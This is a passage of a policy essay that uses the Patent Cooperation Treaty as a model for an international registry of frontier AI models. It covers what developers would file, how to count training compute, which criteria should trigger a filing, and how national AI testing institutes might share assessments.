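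Even the PCT's penalties could help a reluctant developer avoid filing. An inventor corrects a missing signature because otherwise the application counts as withdrawn and the inventor loses the filing date. A developer that never wanted to file could leave out the signature on purpose so that its filing counted as withdrawn. The registry would have to keep a defective filing on record and treat the duty to file as unmet until the developer corrected it. It also couldn't let developers withdraw filings at will, as the PCT lets inventors do.

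### What might make a developer file

Something other than a filing date would have to bring developers into the registry. The developers of greatest concern are those that train a dangerous model, take few precautions, and have no need to sell it abroad, perhaps because they only use it internally. An incentive that appeals only to careful companies with customers in many countries would not attract them.

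One possibility is a single dossier that satisfies many countries' laws. Each state would have to accept it through legislation or through a regulator empowered to accept foreign forms. The state would spend very little money but give up some control over what it receives. Companies that sell in many countries would welcome the dossier, although it would save them little at present, and it would save nothing for a developer with no sales.

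A common form soon loses its value if each state adds its own questions, so the members might promise not to, as they do under the PCT. Only a treaty could make that promise dependable. States would give up more by making it than they do in patent law, because a regulator may learn of a new danger mid-year and want to ask about it at once. The PCT contains a small exception that could serve as a model. Under Article 7, a national office may require drawings that would illustrate an invention even if they aren't needed to understand it. The registry could similarly allow follow-up questions, within a fixed time, on subjects that the dossier already covers. A secretive developer would probably like a limit on extra demands only if the common form required very little.

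A legislature could go further and presume that a developer who has filed complies with national law unless the regulator proves otherwise. EU product law does something similar for manufacturers that follow official European standards. A government that can't test models would find it hard to prove that a developer isn't complying. The presumption would also have to wait for a favourable assessment, because nobody has judged the dossier on the filing date. If filing alone were enough, the developers with the weakest safeguards would gain the most.

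Protection from some liability would address one of the fears Kolt and colleagues list. They propose "safe harbors", rules that shield a company from liability arising from its reports, and suggest existing environmental and financial regulations as models. Each country's legislature would have to grant this protection, since an international secretariat cannot bind a court. It would cost the state almost nothing, but if the protection were broad, people harmed by a model could lose claims they would otherwise have had. Safe harbors might persuade a developer that had found something alarming in its own tests to report it. They would give much less to a developer that hadn't looked, or whose home courts were unlikely to hear a case against it.

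Faster market access is valuable only where developers have to wait. The EU and California have no waiting period, so they would have to introduce one before they could offer to shorten it. They would also need enough staff to review models quickly, and quick reviews may be poor. If a large market had a waiting period, the offer would appeal to any company racing to release a model, including careless companies. It would not affect models that companies use only internally.

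Two further ideas from Kolt and colleagues wouldn't necessarily require new laws. The first is reciprocity, under which only developers that contribute safety information may see what the others contribute. The second resembles a bond, which developers pay in advance and get back in stages as long as they take part in good faith. Reciprocity comes closest to the patent bargain, because those who file get something that outsiders don't, and it would cost governments little. But it would give a company with no interest in its competitors' safety findings no reason to join, and only developers that had already agreed to join would have to pay the bond.

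That leaves a legal duty to file, which several governments already impose. It covers developers that would never volunteer, but it works only if someone can detect those that fail to file. The state has to pay for inspectors and court cases, and it may lose some companies to other countries. State C can demand a filing from any company that wants to sell there, but it cannot require one for a model that Larkfield uses only in its own offices in state A. Coverage of internal deployment would therefore depend on the law of the filing state, whatever the other members agreed.

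The other incentives would work better alongside a duty to file than in place of one. Kolt and colleagues recommend safe harbours together with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. A developer with both a duty to file and a safe harbour would have to file, but would have less reason to avoid tests whose results it might have to explain in court.

### What a dated record could prove

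A registration date would give Larkfield no rights over its competitors, but it could settle disputes about what the company knew and when. Suppose Larkfield files a test report on 3 May showing that its model gives useful help with making a pathogen. It releases the model in June without blocking requests for that help, and in October it faces a lawsuit. It can't then claim that it first learned of the problem over the summer.

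The record could also help the company. If Larkfield had tested for every danger experts knew of in May, the filing would show this, and a court would find it harder to judge the company by what people learned later.

An authority could use the dates to work out which compute threshold applied to a run and whether the developer gave notice before training began. If developers also had to file a forecast of what a model could do, the authority could compare the forecast with the test results and learn how far to trust that developer's next one.

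None of this works if someone can alter the record unnoticed. The PCT's three copies already help, because an altered copy would differ from the other two. A registry could add a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if anyone edits the file. The PCT's single date suits a patent application, which describes an invention as it stood on one day. But a developer revises a safety dossier as new results come in, so a registry would have to date each version and keep the old ones on file.

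A filing date proves that the developer had sent a document by then. It doesn't prove that the contents are true, and a developer that left out a danger it knew about would still have a clean record. Using reports as evidence also conflicts with the safe harbour. If courts can't use a report against the developer that filed it, the report loses much of its value as evidence, but if they can, the developer's lawyers will advise it to write less. One compromise would protect the developer from claims over the act of reporting but let courts consider what it did once it knew of the danger. Each state would have to settle this for itself, since each has its own rules of evidence.

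### Could a developer choose a lenient office?

Rule 19 of WIPO's regulations lets PCT applicants file with the office of the state where they live, the office of the state of which they are nationals, or the International Bureau. If several applicants file together, only one has to qualify, so a multinational company can often choose between many offices.

Most applicants still seem to file at home. In 2025, applicants from South Korea filed 25,016 applications, and the South Korean office received 24,950. Applicants from the United States filed 52,617, and the US office received 49,032. The International Bureau, which accepts applications from residents and nationals of every member state, received 14,246, or about 5% of the world total. Some applicants filing abroad could be offset in these totals by foreign applicants filing at the same office, but applicants have little reason to look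 for a lenient office, because every office makes the same formal check and none can make the patent easier to get.

An AI developer might gain more than an inventor from choosing where to file. An office that wanted to attract AI companies could accept a dossier with little detail, overlook a late one, or leave a low estimate of the computation unchecked. Under Article 16 of the PCT, each receiving office specifies which searching authorities are competent for the applications it receives. If the registry copied that rule, a developer could get a lenient assessor to test its model by choosing the right office. The members' assembly could prevent this by assigning the assessors itself.

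The PCT's residence and nationality rule would do little to stop such a developer. Larkfield could set up a subsidiary in state C and name it as a co-applicant, since the subsidiary would automatically be a national of C. A stricter rule would require each developer to file in the state from which its parent company directs the training. The PCT rule also normally excludes applicants with no tie to a member state. That makes sense for a benefit like a patent, but members of an AI registry might especially want filings from developers in countries that had not joined.

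Alternatively, every developer could file directly with the central secretariat, which would remove the choice of office. Home governments could still obstruct filings. When a national office receives a PCT application it isn't competent to handle, it passes the application to the International Bureau and the applicant keeps the original date, unless national security rules prevent the transfer. The European Patent Convention is harsher on applications that a state has made secret, because the national office must not forward them and they then count as withdrawn. The inventor bears that loss in patent law, but in an AI registry it would fall on the other governments, which would probably lose the dossiers on the most dangerous models first.

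## What a filing would contain

The governments of A, B and C all need to be able to use Larkfield's dossier, whichever office receives it. The PCT solves the equivalent problem for patents by separating form from substance.

### Form and substance under Article 27

In WIPO's text of the treaty, Article 27(1) keeps the form and contents of an application the same for every state, while Article 27(5) lets each state set its own conditions of patentability. The treaty's definition of prior art applies only to the international phase, so a national office can use a different one. Under Article 27(6), a state may also demand evidence that an invention meets the state's conditions. If a country required proof that the heart valve works, its office could ask the Swedish firm for test results, but it couldn't make the firm rewrite its description to fit a national template.

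The common form sets the maximum that states may demand. Article 27(4) lets an office apply its own formal rules if they are easier on the applicant, and Article 27(2) lets it ask for documents that prove statements in the application.

This separation works because an examiner doesn't depend on the applicant for evidence of novelty. If the firm describes its valve badly, the examiner can still search the literature. But a safety dossier consists largely of the developer's own test results, and the choice of tests limits what any reader can conclude. Suppose the common form covers tests of whether a model helps with pathogens and cyberattacks, while the parliament of state C worries mostly about chatbots that manipulate teenagers. C could refuse the model on that ground, but the dossier would give it no evidence of whether the model manipulates teenagers.

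States that worry about the same danger could still disagree over how to test for it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, describes a test that compares how often novices succeed at a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack with and without the model's help. The result depends on who counts as a novice, how long they have, and whether the model's safeguards are switched on. If the common form fixed these conditions, it would also settle much of what "dangerous" means. Developers now make many of these choices themselves, and those with published safety frameworks specify in advance which capabilities they would consider intolerable.

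A registry could standardise how developers report a test and leave each state to decide which tests matter. For every test, Larkfield would state which version of the model it used, whether safeguards were on, how many attempts it made and how it scored them. A counterpart to Article 27(6) would let C request a manipulation test if its law made manipulation a ground for refusal. Thirty states could each request a different test, so the members would need to agree on a core set. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the American think tank CSIS, found four measures for frontier developers that recur in US state bills and international approaches. That makes a shared core plausible, although agreeing on specific tests is harder than agreeing that developers should test their models.

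### The fields already proposed

*AI Model Registries* still has the most detailed list of what a filing would contain. McKernon and colleagues designed its proposal to be "minimal", and developers would mostly report information they already have. The table lists the main fields, the margins of error and the limits on disclosure.

| Field | What the developer would report | Margin or limit |
|---|---|---|
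| Identity | Company's legal name, address and emergency contact; model's name, version and status | None stated |
| Openness | Whether users can obtain the weights, training data or source code | None stated |
| Size | Total parameters, and the average number active in use | Total within 10% |
| Computation | FLOP for training, retraining, fine-tuning and other post-training | Within 10% of an independent assessment |
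| Training data | Number of tokens; types of data, chosen from a list | Within 5%; no sources or copyright status |
| Architecture | General design, number and types of layers | Too little detail to copy the model |
| Hardware | Total speed of the computing clusters; any cloud provider | No locations |
| Security | Protection of weights, data and code | None stated |
| Behaviour | Functions, test methods and results, monitoring after release | None stated |

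A common form could handle most of these fields. Every government can use the same token count, for example, whatever it thinks about AI. The last row would cause the disputes described above, because it contains the evidence that states would base their decisions on.

The proposal would require developers to register a model only before deploying it publicly. McKernon and colleagues considered earlier registration but concluded that the information would be less reliable and the burden greater, particularly for models that a company never releases. A registry of training runs would need an earlier filing with planned figures, which the developer would later replace with actual ones.

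Anthropic's more recent *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three more fields about the developer's research as a whole: how much of the company's AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how the company divides its computing power. These figures could show that development was speeding up before any new model was ready to register. Because they describe a company over several months, they would fit better in a regular company report than in the dossier for a single training run.

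### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Unlike a list of test results, it explains why a model is safe enough to use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long written safety cases for regulators.

The writer starts with a claim and breaks it down into smaller claims that evidence can support. Larkfield might claim that selling access to its model from its own servers would not noticeably help an untrained person make a pathogen. It could support this with three smaller claims:

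- Without safeguards, the model gives novices only limited help.
- The company's filters block nearly all requests for that help.
- Staff can identify and cut off customers who keep trying.

Each claim in the safety case would cite particular tests, and the case would also state what could prove it wrong, such as a new way to bypass the filters. The EU's Model Report must already contain a similar justification.

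The safety case depends on the stated use, so a state considering open publication would need a different one from a state considering hosted access, even with the same model and many of the same test results. If Larkfield published the weights, users could remove the filters and staff could no longer cut anyone off, so only the claim about limited help would remain.

A common form can prescribe the structure of the argument, but not how much risk is acceptable. Two governments could read the same case and reach different decisions, much as two patent offices can disagree over whether an invention is obvious. Developers may also write persuasive cases for weak evidence. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a promise to write a viable safety case as easier to game than a limit on a concrete measurement. States would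 therefore need the test results behind each claim, and a rule like the treaty's Article 27(2) would let them request those results.

### Two ways to count a training run

The computation field looks like the simplest in the dossier. A developer can calculate it from the model's design or from the hardware. Take a run somewhat larger than Larkfield's, for a model with 10¹² active parameters and 5 × 10¹³ tokens of training data. The rule of thumb gives

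6 × *N* × *D* = 6 × 10¹² × 5 × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations for each parameter and token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four.

For the hardware method, suppose the developer used 100,000 chips for 100 days, or 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds. Each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 35% of that speed. This share is called utilisation. The total is

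10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.02 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The two results agree to within 1%, but only because the example assumes a convenient utilisation. At 25% the hardware method would give 2.2 × 10²⁶, and at 45%, 3.9 × 10²⁶. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* accepts both methods and considers the first more precise. It describes the second as chip-days multiplied by the chip's peak speed and does not mention utilisation. Taken literally, that formula would give 8.6 × 10²⁶, nearly three times the first method's result.

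Recomputation can also make the methods produce different totals. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and calculate them again later. If they recalculate everything, the chips perform about eight operations per parameter per token, and the total rises to 4 × 10²⁶. The Forum recommends leaving out the repeated operations because they don't make the model more capable. It would also count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, and allow approximations that change the total by less than 5%.

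A registry would have to choose one set of rules, because the choice can affect whether a model crosses a threshold. A filing should also name the method and give its inputs, so that a reader can redo the calculation.

### Where the figure becomes disputable

The formula suits pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model attempts tasks, and the developer's software scores the attempts and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose the model above writes 10¹⁴ tokens of attempts and the developer trains it on the best tenth. The training takes 6 × 10¹² × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Writing the attempts takes another 2 × 10¹² × 10¹⁴ = 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, because writing uses only the two prediction operations. The developer could report a total of 3.6 × 10²⁶ or 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, depending on whether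 the writing counts as training.

Synthetic data, which is training text written by another model, presents a similar choice. So does distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Say the model above writes 3 × 10¹³ tokens for a student with 10¹¹ parameters. There are three plausible totals for the student:

- 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its own training
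- 7.8 × 10²⁵ if the teacher's writing counts too
- about 3.8 × 10²⁶ if the teacher's training also counts.

Only the last total exceeds California's threshold. The Forum's principles don't cover this case directly. They exclude discarded versions of a model because information from those versions doesn't enter the final one. By the same reasoning, the teacher's computation should count because the student learned from the teacher, but then even a small student of a very large teacher would qualify as a frontier model.

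The registry could avoid much of this argument by collecting separate figures for pretraining, reinforcement learning, the model's own attempts and synthetic data, along with the names of any teacher models. Each state could then add up the figures that count under its law. The PCT handles prior art similarly. It sets one definition for the shared search, and each state can apply its own afterwards.

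Developers also produce many variants of one base model. The Forum would have them report only the best variant of each base model every six months, and would let them define "best". McKernon and colleagues would group variants into a family and require a full new entry when one exceeded the family's previous maximum by around 20% in size, computation or data, or in a dangerous capability. Both rules reduce paperwork, but both could miss a less capable variant with its safeguards removed, which could be more dangerous than the best one. The registry could require a short entry for any variant with weaker safeguards.

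### Strong models below the threshold

Even an exact compute figure can be a poor guide to a model's abilities. Kaplan (2026) revealed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. These included models that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). In a forum post about the disclosure, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) writes that many used considerably less and that the figures include post-training. California's threshold, and New York's from January, would therefore miss some of the world's strongest models.

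Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes this to better algorithms, which let developers get more from the same computation. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports his view that a company could even stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. In 2024, McKernon and colleagues cited estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved every eight to nine months. At that rate, Larkfield could match its planned model with less than 10²⁶ FLOP if it waited a little over two months.

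Anthropic now supports a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible than one that would mainly burden competitors.

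The investor David Sacks objects that a bill with the lower threshold would eventually cover much smaller start-ups (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Both sides have a point, because a fixed threshold will miss strong models as algorithms improve and cover ordinary companies as chips get cheaper.

Computation still has an advantage as a trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. The registry could therefore require developers to register planned runs above a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, provided that a different criterion determines which models need a full dossier.

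### Loss, capability and money as triggers

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed pretraining loss as a measure. It shows how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate to be one of several measures. It reflects improvements in algorithms as well as computation, and a developer knows it before reinforcement learning begins. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous years. A FLOP count alone might not have revealed this acceleration.

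Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on the AECI, Anthropic's index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. A limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

Loss is also easy to manipulate. Larsen and colleagues point out that a developer could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. Customers don't buy a model for its loss, as Kaplan observes, so making the figure worse would hardly hurt a developer's business. Companies also measure loss on different data, which makes comparisons between them unreliable. A registry could usefully collect loss figures to track one developer's progress, but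 they would make a weak legal trigger.

A capability trigger would come closer to what governments care about. The US federal framework already uses one, a score on a classified cyber benchmark. Kaplan considers general capability scores harder to game than loss, since a company that wanted a low score would have to sell a worse product or lie. However, the score depends on how hard the tester tries to get good results from the model. For the AECI, Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configurations and OpenAI's in their public ones, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. A capability trigger would need a common test procedure, and it could apply only once there was a model to test.

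Money is easier to measure. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* suggested covering developers with annual revenue of around $100 million, or research or capital spending of around $1 billion. Accountants already produce these figures, and governments can know them before a training run starts. A revenue threshold alone would miss a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing, but a spending threshold would include it. Spending also reflects the experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning that now take up much of developers' computing power, however many FLOPs the final training run uses. A spending threshold would also cover some large companies that buy chips but train no frontier models, although they could file a statement saying so.

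The most workable system would require developers to register if their spending was high enough or they planned a run above 10²⁵ FLOP, and to submit a full dossier if their model was capable enough. A start-up that crossed the compute threshold with a mediocre model would file little more than its name and a few figures. Anthropic's efficient models would need a full dossier because of their capabilities, however little compute they used.

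### A shared core with regional modules

Drug companies faced a similar problem when they sought approval for one medicine in several markets. In 2000, regulators and industry bodies from the EU, Japan and the United States agreed on the Common Technical Document, which divides an application into five modules. Four are the same everywhere and contain summaries, information on the drug's quality, laboratory and animal studies, and clinical studies. Module 1 differs by region and holds items such as local forms and the proposed product label. Each regulator still decides for itself whether to approve the medicine.

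For AI, the shared core could contain the developer's identity, the computation figures, the security measures, the core tests and the safety case. The EU's regional module could cover fundamental rights, and China's could hold its keyword lists and test questions. This would ease the dispute over length, because California could accept a short core while the EU kept collecting its sample outputs separately. But Article 27(1) forbids such regional modules for patents. Members could limit the modules' growth by requiring each state to publish its module in advance and tie every question to a harm named in its law.

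The medicines format organises the studies a company has done. Other guidelines, which the same regulators and companies had been negotiating since 1990, cover which studies are necessary. One of them lets a regulator ask for a "bridging study" if it doubts that foreign trial results apply to its own population. An AI regulator might similarly doubt safeguards that the developer had tested only in English, and ask for a smaller test in the local language.

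AI has far fewer agreed methods to report in such a format. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises an OpenAI proposal for describing its legal structure in far more detail than its measurement methods and threshold definitions, on which the rest depends. Governments could agree on chapter headings within months, but the results reported under them would not be comparable until governments also agreed on methods.

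### Keeping a dossier current

Patent applicants may correct and narrow an application, but Articles 19(2) and 28(2) of the PCT bar them from amending it to go beyond what it originally disclosed, unless a state's own law allows it. If the Swedish firm invents a better coating in month 20, it has to file a new application because it can't add the coating to the first one and claim the original date.

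A safety dossier has to grow in the way these articles forbid. Before training, Larkfield can supply only a plan and an estimate of the computation. The test results come later, and after release the company may find that users have got around its filters. A dossier that stayed within its original disclosure would badly mislead an assessor. But the reason for the patent rule still applies, because a developer shouldn't be able to pass off new knowledge as old. Dated versions would prevent this while letting Larkfield add any new information.

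McKernon and colleagues chose updates every six months because they thought quarterly updates would burden developers without revealing much more, and yearly ones would soon be out of date. Development has since sped up, and six months now looks long. The figures that 机器之心 reproduces show three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026, with AECI scores of 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3. The September model outscored Claude Fable 5.2, which was the company's strongest public model in December and scored 179.4. A developer that filed in July and updated in January could have built and used all three unreleased models between filings.

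Particular events should therefore trigger an update, with the six-monthly one as a minimum. Larkfield would update its dossier when pretraining ended, before its staff first used the model for their work, before each public release, and whenever it weakened a safeguard or found that one had failed. A large gain in capability should also trigger an update, but a percentage is a poor way to define one. On the AECI, o3's score of 149 is only 17% above GPT-4o's 127, so applying the 20% margin to that index would have let OpenAI list o3 as a minor version of GPT-4o. The members should instead name specific abilities, such as completing a simulated cyberattack without help, and require an update when a model first demonstrates one.

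## Whether one assessment can serve many governments

The governments of A, B and C still have to assess Larkfield's dossier, however often Larkfield updates it. The registry would give most of that work to one assessing authority, much as the PCT leaves the search for prior art to one patent office. National offices have received the resulting search reports since 1978, but many still repeat at least part of the search.

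### How the international search works

Under Article 15 of the treaty, a searching authority must search every international application for as much relevant prior art as its facilities allow, and must always consult a minimum collection of documents. A 2010 study by WIPO found that most national offices could search considerably less than that minimum. The treaty defines prior art broadly so that the search report covers anything that might count as prior art under any member's law.

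Under Article 16 of the treaty, the Assembly of member states appoints the searching authorities for fixed periods. Each signs an agreement to follow the common search rules and must keep meeting minimum requirements for staff and documentation. The regulations require at least 100 full-time employees with the technical qualifications to search. The drafters expected a single authority to take over eventually, and the article still describes having several as a temporary arrangement. Twenty-five authorities issued search reports in 2025.

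If an application is too unclear for a meaningful search, Article 17 requires an authority to declare this and issue no search report. Otherwise, Article 18 requires a report in a standard form within a set time.

In the optional preliminary examination, the examiner gives a non-binding opinion under Article 33 on whether the invention appears new, inventive and industrially applicable, using the treaty's own definitions of those terms. Article 35 bars the examiner from stating in the report whether the invention is patentable under any national law. For the heart valve, the examiner could write that one claim looks obvious in light of two earlier documents, but not that India should refuse it.

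An AI assessor could work under the same restriction. B's institute might report that Larkfield's model helped novices through most steps of a simulated biological attack, and leave each government to decide whether that was too much help. The experience of patent offices suggests that the more factual parts of such a report would be the most useful. The offices told WIPO that the international opinion was a better guide to novelty, which mostly involves comparing documents, than to inventive step, where national tests differ more.

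### Why offices distrusted the reports

The PCT's founders expected some offices to distrust searches done elsewhere. They argued in 1970 that even a sceptical office would get a "flying start", because checking and completing an existing search takes less work than starting from nothing. Forty years later, WIPO judged the PCT extremely successful as a filing tool for applicants but "much less successful" as a way for offices to process applications, and many offices were still distrustful.

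One reason was that some search reports were late. In 2009, the International Bureau published 26% of applications without a search report, because the report wasn't ready. Over 6% of search reports arrived more than 30 months after the priority date, when the national phase might already have begun. A national office still waiting for a report at that point had to delay its own work or search without it.

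Offices also doubted the quality of the searches. They complained that authorities mostly cited documents from their own collections and that some cited very little scientific literature. An authority working in English was unlikely to have searched a Korean collection as thoroughly as the Korean office would. The reports varied from one authority to another and usually recorded so little of the search strategy that a reader couldn't tell how thorough the examiner had been. One office suspected that some authorities took less care over the preliminary reports because they aren't binding.

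WIPO couldn't say how far these complaints were justified, because offices had no agreed method for measuring the quality of a search and examiners tend to remember the bad reports. Even so, every office that answered the relevant part of WIPO's questionnaire found the search reports useful. Some ran their own full search and used the international one as a cross-check. Others searched only documents in their national language, or looked for applications that had become public since the first search. Others accepted the report without question, in some cases because they had nobody to search further. One small office had finished processing fewer than 10% of the applications it had received over ten years, and badly needed other offices' results.

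Examiners who could choose how much to search again were more suspicious of reports that cited only background documents, which meant the earlier search had found nothing against the invention. This is reasonable, since an examiner can check a damaging document by reading it but can't easily check that none exists. A report that an AI model is safe would face the same suspicion.

Some authorities even repeated their own searches in the national phase. WIPO thought it essential that an office rely on its own international search, because other offices would otherwise assume its reports were poor.

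### Faster reports, joint searches and the Patent Prosecution Highway

Lateness is now a much smaller problem. WIPO's figures for 2025 show that authorities met the deadline for 87.7% of the search reports due within the usual three months and 98.1% of the rest, which were due within nine. The European Patent Office, which writes more reports than any other authority, met the three-month deadline only 73.6% of the time, while Japan's office always met it.

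WIPO gives each authority's share of applications published with a search report, but no overall figure. Weighting those shares by the number of reports each authority issued suggests that the Bureau published about 2% of applications without a search report, compared with 26% in 2009.

The five largest patent offices (the Chinese, European, Japanese, South Korean and American) tried to improve quality with joint searches. From July 2018 to June 2020, an examiner in one office drafted a report as usual and sent it to examiners in the other four, who suggested additions. The European Patent Office's *IP5 PCT Collaborative Search and Examination* (2022) reports that, across 468 applications, the average number of cited documents rose from 6.1 to 8.1. The final report cited something that was not in the draft in 70% of cases, and in 53% it added documents that counted directly against the invention.

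The figures suggest that a competent examiner at a major office regularly misses documents that colleagues elsewhere would find, although the European Patent Office cautions that more citations don't necessarily make a better report. Applicants liked the extra certainty, and 88% of survey respondents called the scheme beneficial or highly beneficial. But twice as many said they probably wouldn't pay the five offices' combined search fees as said they would.

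Under the Patent Prosecution Highway, an applicant who has convinced one office that a claim is patentable can ask a second office to fast-track the matching claims. The second office can use the first office's results but makes its own decision. Applicants made 9,141 requests based on PCT reports in 2025, few compared with the 645,100 national phase entries in 2024. In at least 1,846 of those requests, about a fifth, the office receiving the request had written the PCT report itself.

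The US patent office (USPTO) is now using the international reports to put pressure on applicants. Under its *PCT Informed Examination Request Pilot Program* (2026), which began in April, the office selects unexamined applications that came through the PCT. Each applicant must consider the international report and then choose to proceed, wait 12 months or abandon the application. Applicants who don't respond lose their applications. The USPTO hopes this will shorten its queue, but its own examiners still examine every application that goes ahead.

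### Thomas's case against the shared search

In *Reprioritizing International Patent Law*, the legal scholar Thomas (2026) concludes that the treaty has failed to get patent offices to share work or to reduce their workloads, and that it now worsens the inefficiencies it was meant to fix. Thomas argues that it remains popular mainly because it lets inventors delay filing in each country. Thomas also objects that PCT fees largely finance WIPO and so divert money from examining patents.

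Applicants' behaviour supports the point about delay. Until the member states changed Article 22 in 2001, an applicant generally had to request a preliminary examination to get 30 months before the national phase instead of 20, and most did. The longer period is now automatic. In 2025, authorities issued about 264,000 search reports, but only 7,466 preliminary examination reports and 35 reports from optional supplementary searches. Price probably explains some of this, but few applicants seem willing to pay for more assessment when it gives them no extra time.

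WIPO argued in 2010 that the treaty's design was sound but that offices weren't using it as intended. It considered work-sharing central to the PCT, but had never wanted national offices to stop searching. In its view, a second search in another language adds something, and each state should decide how much of the first search to reuse. WIPO also relied heavily on PCT fees to fund technical assistance to developing countries, one of the treaty's original aims. The USPTO (2026) takes a similar view of the design. It calls the treaty "highly successful" and wants to modernise its administration without changing the text.

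Both sides can be right about what they measure. The treaty works well for applicants, and its reports now mostly arrive on time. But WIPO's performance figures don't show how many hours of searching the reports save a national examiner, and that number would settle the dispute over workload.

Thomas proposes an additional route, run by the patent offices themselves, in which one filing with one office would count as a direct national filing in the others. An AI registry like this would keep the single filing but drop the shared assessment. That is reasonable for patents, particularly if AI tools help each office search the literature for itself, as Thomas expects. State C would benefit much less. AI agents might also help its officials run safety tests, but only if Larkfield let them use the model. Without access or a shared assessment, C would have no independent way to judge the dossier.

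### What the AI institutes have tested together

The closest thing to a group of searching authorities for AI is a network of government testing bodies. It was founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain's AI Security Institute lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States (UK AISI, 2026). They have worked on common testing methods, which is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to act on each other's findings.

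The first joint exercise was a pilot in November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had published, on academic knowledge, several languages, and whether it invented facts that weren't in a supplied text.

In February 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) ran a larger exercise to find out whether test results change with the language of the test and how well AI graders perform against human ones. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the work, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), and six other members took part. They gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent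 and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. Both people and an AI model graded the answers.

The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and so did the reliability of the AI grader. The testers found that literal translation wasn't enough, because a prompt has to make sense in the local culture. An assessment done only in English could therefore mislead a government whose citizens would use the model in Kiswahili. Patent offices make the same complaint about searches that overlook documents in their own language.

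The third exercise, in July 2025, covered agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine participants. One group tested for leaks of sensitive information and for fraud, and another tested cyberattack skills. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The participants ran public benchmarks on a mix of open and closed models, and focused more on problems with testing methods than on what the models could do. The results therefore give a government little basis for deciding whether to allow any particular model.

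The United States is absent from the published lists of participants in the second and third exercises, although it belongs to the network and most of the leading developers are based there. Its institute may have the best chance of testing those developers' unreleased models, so a shared assessment without it would be much weaker.

The members have begun to write down what they agree on. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, from NIST, the American standards agency, announces a list of key practices for automated tests and questions the members haven't settled. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* presents this work as part of a shift towards the science of testing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), published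 in July, gives guidance on running a test, tracking its results and finding faults in it. Together these documents could become a counterpart to the PCT's common search rules, although PCT authorities sign an agreement to follow theirs.

### Why a model is harder to assess than an invention

An AI tester needs the model itself, and ordinary customer access may not be enough. To learn what Larkfield's model could do for someone who got past its filters, B's institute would need a version with the filters off, permission to run dangerous tests, and time to run them. The registry could borrow from Article 17 and have an assessor without enough access declare that no meaningful assessment was possible, so that nobody mistook a superficial test for a favourable result.

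Two competent institutes can also get very different results from the same model. Suppose that it completes a simulated cyberattack in 5% of attempts. An institute that allows one attempt will report a success rate of about 5%. Another might allow ten attempts and count the task as solved if any of them works. If the attempts are independent, it will report

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Neither institute has made a mistake. The first figure is more relevant to an attacker who will get caught after a single failure, and the second to one who can keep trying. Better prompts, more computing time or an extra software tool could also change the rate. A government that sees only the headline figure can't tell whether one model's figure is higher because the model is more dangerous or because its tester tried harder.

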